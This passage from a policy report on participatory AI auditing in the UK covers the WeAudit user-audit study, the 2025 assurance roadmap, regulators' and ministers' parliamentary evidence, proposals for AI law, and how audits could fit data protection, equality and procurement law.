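The list also shows that AISI still works on social effects. Its researchers have studied whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, how AI models persuade people and how criminals might use AI for fraud. RealityTest, a benchmark from June 2026, checks whether AI systems disclose what they are when someone asks. AISI based it on how real users ask this in five languages. It is the closest work on the list to a participatory audit, but it uses people's behaviour as test material, and there is no sign that the users decided what counted as a good answer.

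AISI has also funded outside research on AI's social effects. In October 2024 it invited researchers from academia, industry and civil society to apply for grants of up to £200,000 for "systemic AI safety", and in April 2025 it announced 20 awards. Applying to a similar call would be a natural way for PHAWM's researchers to work with AISI.

### WeAudit and user audits of generative models

The best evidence on whether lay auditors could contribute to tests of a general-purpose model comes from the United States. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system that lets ordinary users audit an image generator. They designed it after working with 11 users and seven industry practitioners.

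A user types two prompts and sees the resulting images side by side. She can browse 50 examples from earlier expert audits and see which topics other users have neglected. If something looks harmful, she fills in a form describing what she saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what a better result would look like. Other users discuss the reports in a forum, and a separate group checks whether the reports make sense.

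In the main study, 45 students at a US university spent 40 minutes auditing Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator, and submitted 164 reports. About three-quarters of the reports compared different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality. Side-by-side viewing seems to be a simple way to help people notice such differences, though the study had no comparison group without the feature.

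The reports were less varied than the researchers had hoped. Race accounted for 37% of the tags for affected groups and gender for 32%, and no report combined, for example, income level and age. Students who viewed more examples reported more problems per prompt, with a correlation of 0.77, though keener students may have done more of both. Those who viewed many examples often submitted close variations on them. PHAWM's participants also found examples helpful, so examples in its workbench may likewise help people get started but steer what they report.

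Deng and colleagues paid 84 online workers to check the reports. On average, 80% of the workers could understand why the reporter saw a harm. In a few cases most workers could not, although every member of the research team could. The researchers suspect that those reporters belonged to groups that were rare among the workers. If so, a majority vote would discard some of the findings that justify consulting lay people.

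All ten industry practitioners who reviewed the results found that the reports gave them insights they could act on. However, they were only describing what they might do, and nobody fixed a product as part of the study. For *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), researchers followed up on this point by showing four e-commerce practitioners records from user audits and asking what else they would need before acting on a finding. Four people from one industry are too few to settle the matter, but PHAWM will have to answer the same question.

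WeAudit also gives some support to PHAWM's choice to audit applications rather than general-purpose models, which have no single setting in which to judge them. One student found it hard to say whom an image would harm without knowing where someone would use it, and another wanted to know a specific use before describing a better result.

The two approaches could still be combined. The student's discovery about "Pakistani people" rests on a handful of images, and an expert could test it by generating thousands that differ only in the nationality named in the prompt. AISI would probably not take up this finding, because ministers have told it not to focus on bias, so the developer would have to. Fraud is within AISI's remit, however. People who have lost money to scams could explain what convinced them, and AISI could build those features into its tests of whether a model will help a fraudster.

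## UK auditing policy and proposals for AI law, 2025 to December 2026

A PHAWM audit's findings have no legal force of their own, so their effect depends on other laws and the regulators who enforce them. Between 2025 and December 2026, the government tried to raise the quality of AI auditing and sought new powers over AI in essential services. It rejected calls for a law on frontier AI.

### The 2025 assurance roadmap

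The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* in September 2025. Third-party assurance means checks by someone independent of the organisation that makes or uses a system. By the government's count, 524 firms in the UK sold AI assurance and together added about £1 billion a year to the economy. The department wanted that market to grow, but it saw much the same obstacles that people consulted for the DRCF's 2022 paper had described. Buyers could not easily tell a good auditor from a bad one, too few people had the right mix of skills, and companies were reluctant to let outsiders see their models and data.

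The department considered certifying individual auditors, certifying their methods or accrediting firms. It preferred to start with individuals because technical standards for the methods were still immature. A consortium would write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and work out what information auditors need from companies. An £11 million fund would pay for new assurance techniques. The roadmap did not require anyone to commission an audit or open a system to an auditor.

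PHAWM does not fit this plan well. A professional register could cover the person who runs a workshop, but it would never include the patients or parents who make the workshop valuable. The hospital admissions workshops suggest that an audit needs both the professional and the participants. A registered professional could take responsibility for how harm is measured, while the participants choose which harm to measure.

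### What regulators told Parliament in February 2026

In November 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published the results of its audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, such as a particular sex or ethnicity, and others guessed a candidate's gender or ethnicity from a name. The ICO made almost 300 recommendations. But the companies had agreed to take part, and the ICO's auditors, rather than job applicants, decided what to check.

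New powers under the Data (Use and Access) Act make auditing less dependent on a company's consent. William Malcolm of the ICO described them in evidence on 4 February 2026, which appears in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). The ICO will be able to require a technical report on a system from a third party, at the provider's expense, and to compel witnesses. This is probably a bigger change for auditing than anything in the roadmap, although the powers apply only where a system uses personal data and Malcolm expected to use them only "in appropriate cases".

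Malcolm also warned that collecting less personal data can make a system more biased. The SPARRA participants had a related problem because they lacked the income data to compare rich and poor patients. Data protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need, so an auditor has to justify asking for extra data to test fairness.

The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces equality law in Great Britain, lacked money more than powers. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said it could already examine the data behind a system that seemed to discriminate. But its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she described as a 35% cut over ten years. The government had promised to discuss regulators' future capacity before its spending review, but she said it had held no such discussion with the EHRC. Ofcom, by contrast, had about 60 specialists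 in AI and machine learning.

Stephenson's examples also showed why testing an algorithm can miss part of the harm. A Home Office report had found false match rates of up to 9.9% for black women in the facial recognition software used on the police national database, an error that an expert can measure in a laboratory. Stephenson added that police in London had used live facial recognition much more in areas with larger ethnic minority populations. That pattern results from decisions about where to put the cameras, and residents may notice it before a software tester does.

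The EHRC and the ICO told Baroness Chakrabarti that they had no power to approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. The third regulator did not answer her question directly, but did not claim such a power either. The DRCF had run a one-off project on fairness in AI with the EHRC, but Stephenson thought regulators needed funding to work together as well as to do their own jobs.

Three weeks later the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. In the transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he argued that existing law applies to AI as it does to any other statistical method. He said most regulators would check compliance after release, while AISI examined the most advanced models beforehand. He named one case in which an organisation must meet conditions first, which is when it lets a system make decisions automatically.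 That case excludes many of the tools PHAWM was designed for. SPARRA, for example, produces a score for a health professional to consider, so the rules for automated decisions probably do not cover it.

### New ministers and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. On 20 July he promoted Narayan to minister of state, attending Cabinet, in both the Cabinet Office and a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had written the 2023 white paper and the assurance roadmap, no longer existed under that name.

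The government's priorities also shifted. In February Narayan welcomed an international debate that dealt less with "very long-term" questions and more with harms people were already experiencing. By the autumn ministers were talking mainly about AI agents that act beyond their instructions. In a letter to the Commons business committee on 23 September, Narayan (2026) said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

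Narayan told Parliament on 12 October that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and that the government would explore how British hardware expertise could help to verify developers' claims. He also wanted to strengthen the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water. Ministers were considering how to get near misses reported and learn from AI incidents.

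The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, it was meant to help the government understand AI cyber incidents and prevent them from recurring, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interpreted it much more broadly. She wrote that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models, and sanction those that refused. If an energy company used an AI model, she wrote, both the model and its developer might count as a critical supplier. She objected that Parliament would have very little time to examine such a broad power.

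Both readings can be right, since an amendment with a narrow purpose can still create a wide power, and much will depend on the secondary legislation. On either reading, the Bill would do little for someone with a complaint about unfair treatment. If SPARRA underestimated the risk to poorer patients for years, the health service would have nothing to report under the Bill, because there would have been no cyber incident.

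### Two parliamentary proposals for AI law

Two committees wanted the government to go further. One was the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which received more than 70 written submissions to its inquiry and published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September. It heard about AI that profiled prisoners in ways that disproportionately affected ethnic minorities, and AI that flagged workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee concluded that the law was "patchy and confused" and that large developers had too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems.

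The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, started with frontier models. In October it began a long-term inquiry by questioning former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, and then representatives of four large AI companies, as it announced in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), followed on 18 November and identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements.

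| | Joint Committee on Human Rights | Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Discrimination, loss of privacy and the lack of a remedy | Misuse of frontier models, cyberattacks and loss of control |
| New law | An AI Bill that bans the most dangerous uses and regulates others by risk | Targeted legislation and a duty on developers to prevent harm |
| Enforcement | A new AI regulator and strong sanctions | Powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment |
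| Testing | Proposals cover prior approval for high-risk activities | Legal powers of access to models, and evidence of safety before release |
| Independent verification | Proposals cover due diligence and transparency, with a regulator to oversee AI | Outside checks on developers' safety claims |
| Redress | An effective remedy, with responsibility on those best able to prevent harm | Better rules on liability, and a digital rights framework with remedies |

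The business committee argued for legal powers because AISI relies on voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that it will see a model before release, that a developer will disclose an incident, or that anyone will act if AISI and the developer disagree about safety. AISI "is not a regulator", and the committee thought that a government accountable to Parliament should decide what risks are acceptable.

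The proposal from the Joint Committee on Human Rights would help PHAWM more. Its examples concern particular uses of AI on particular people, which is what participatory audits examine, and a single regulator would give the project one body to approach for recognition. The committee also placed much of the problem before deployment, in design, development and the lack of testing by regulators. Participants could help a regulator decide which harms to test for at that stage.

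The business committee's proposals leave less room for PHAWM's method. The committee calls for independent verification of claims such as a developer's claim that it can contain a dangerous model, which patients or parents cannot check. Its digital rights framework suits PHAWM better, since a person seeking a remedy needs evidence of what the system did to them.

### The case for international agreement first

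On 30 November, Burnham said he wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Under the compact, humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI is used for good. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The Budget had put another £500 million towards cyber defences, protection for public services and the testing of frontier AI.

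Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) confirmed that ministers want common international safeguards before dedicated domestic legislation. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, defended this order on the BBC on 6 December. Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026) reported that he opposed making independent testing before release a legal duty. He feared that Britain would lose access to frontier models, and he said that no single country could pass such a law. Officials also worried that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if Britain created a new regulator. Corbett's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (2026) quoted Reynolds as saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law.

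The fear about access has some basis. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, which has a general AI law. The four-point gap is at best a rough guide to the effect of an AI law, because the UK and the EU differ in other ways too. It suggests a few extra delays more than a general loss of access, though losing one important model for a few months could matter a good deal for cyber defence. Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

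The argument may hold for frontier models, but it does not settle whether to regulate how organisations use AI. If a Scottish health board had to audit a risk score that did not use OpenAI's model, OpenAI would have little reason to keep that model out of Britain. The human rights committee wants to move responsibility from users to developers, which would bring the access problem back, but Parliament could require audits of public bodies or employers without shifting that responsibility.

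The UK has also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but had not ratified it when Narayan gave evidence in February 2026. He saw no significant obstacle and attributed the delay to the amount of work involved. The regulators doubted that the convention would add to their powers, so ratifying it would be a modest step. Still, the delay makes it harder to accept that ministers are waiting only for other countries.

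Ministers have answered parts of both reports in public. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) wrote that his committee's report had set out many of the principles the prime minister adopted on 30 November. The clearest overlap is independent checking, but Burnham asked companies to cooperate, while Byrne's committee wanted legal powers. Six days later, Reynolds rejected a duty to test. The human rights committee had given the government two months to respond, until mid-November. The plans ministers have described since then do not include the AI Bill or regulator that the committee proposed.

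### Where a PHAWM audit could count under existing law

Without a new law, the data protection impact assessment is probably PHAWM's best opportunity. UK law requires an organisation to carry one out before using personal data in a way likely to create a high risk for people. The organisation must describe the processing, show that it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out safeguards. Where appropriate, it must also seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. If a high risk remains, the organisation must consult the ICO before starting, though Malcolm said the ICO has "no veto as such".

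Organisations can meet the requirement to seek views with a short survey. A PHAWM audit would give them a list of impacts in people's own words, an attempt to measure those impacts and an action plan. The assessment should come before the processing, but PHAWM's participants need something to examine, so the audit could use a prototype or a limited trial. For a system already in use, the audit could support a review of the original assessment. The organisation would not generally have to publish the assessment or the audit.

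The Equality Act 2010 also requires public bodies to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination, advance equality of opportunity and foster good relations between groups. This equality duty covers how a body considers equality and does not guarantee a fair result. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached the duty in its use of live facial recognition, because the force had not checked, directly or through independent verification, whether the software was biased by race or sex. The supplier had kept its training data confidential, but the court held that this did not excuse the force from its duty.

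An audit could therefore help a public body show that it had looked for bias, but the audit would need sound measurements as well as participants' opinions. A body that ignored a failing grade might be in a weaker legal position than before the audit. That risk could discourage some organisations from auditing, but it would also give those that did a reason to act on the findings.

The duty is stronger in Scotland, where PHAWM is based. Scottish regulations require many public bodies to assess how new or revised policies affect equality and to consider relevant evidence, including evidence from people with protected characteristics. The SPARRA participants worried most about patients with few resources, but poverty is not a protected characteristic. A separate Scottish duty partly covers that concern by requiring certain public bodies to consider how their strategic decisions could reduce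 inequalities caused by socio-economic disadvantage. A decision to rely on SPARRA across the health service might count as strategic, but a change to one surgery's software probably would not.

The Procurement Act 2023, which has governed most public purchasing outside Scotland since February 2025, does not require an AI audit. It lets a public body choose its own criteria for awarding a contract if they relate to the contract and are clear, measurable and proportionate. Scotland has its own rules, which also let buyers set quality criteria.

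A buyer would do better to hold a PHAWM workshop before inviting bids, and turn its findings into a requirement for every supplier, than simply to demand a PHAWM pass. Each participant sets their own criteria, so passes from two groups would not be comparable, and a losing bidder could reasonably complain. After a workshop, a health board could ask every supplier to compare predicted with actual admissions for the groups that patients had named. The participants would then influence the purchase before the board had spent any money, when suppliers have most reason to listen.

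Certification is currently the weakest legal route, because no general UK law requires an AI system to have a certificate. The ICO can approve data protection certification schemes, but joining one is voluntary. Companies can also seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. That certificate covers how an organisation runs its AI work and does not show that a particular product treats people fairly.

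A PHAWM certificate could add evidence that affected people had examined one application in use. It would be more credible if it certified how the audit was done, including whom the instigator invited, what the participants found and what changed afterwards. A claim that the application is fair would be much harder to defend, since another group might reach a different verdict. Backing from the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which checks the bodies that issue certificates, would help buyers trust the certificate.

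PHAWM's announcements cite the EU AI Act, which requires more. Public bodies and some private organisations that use certain high-risk systems must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they might suffer. PHAWM's workshops produce much of that information. The Act can apply to British companies that sell AI in the EU or whose systems produce results for use there, but it would not apply to a tool like SPARRA, which the health service uses only in Scotland.

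No UK regulator appears to have adopted or endorsed the workbench. The ICO seems the best to approach first, because it covers every sector that uses personal data and already oversees a requirement to seek people's views. It could start, without a new law, by saying in its guidance that a well-documented participatory audit is one acceptable way to meet that requirement.
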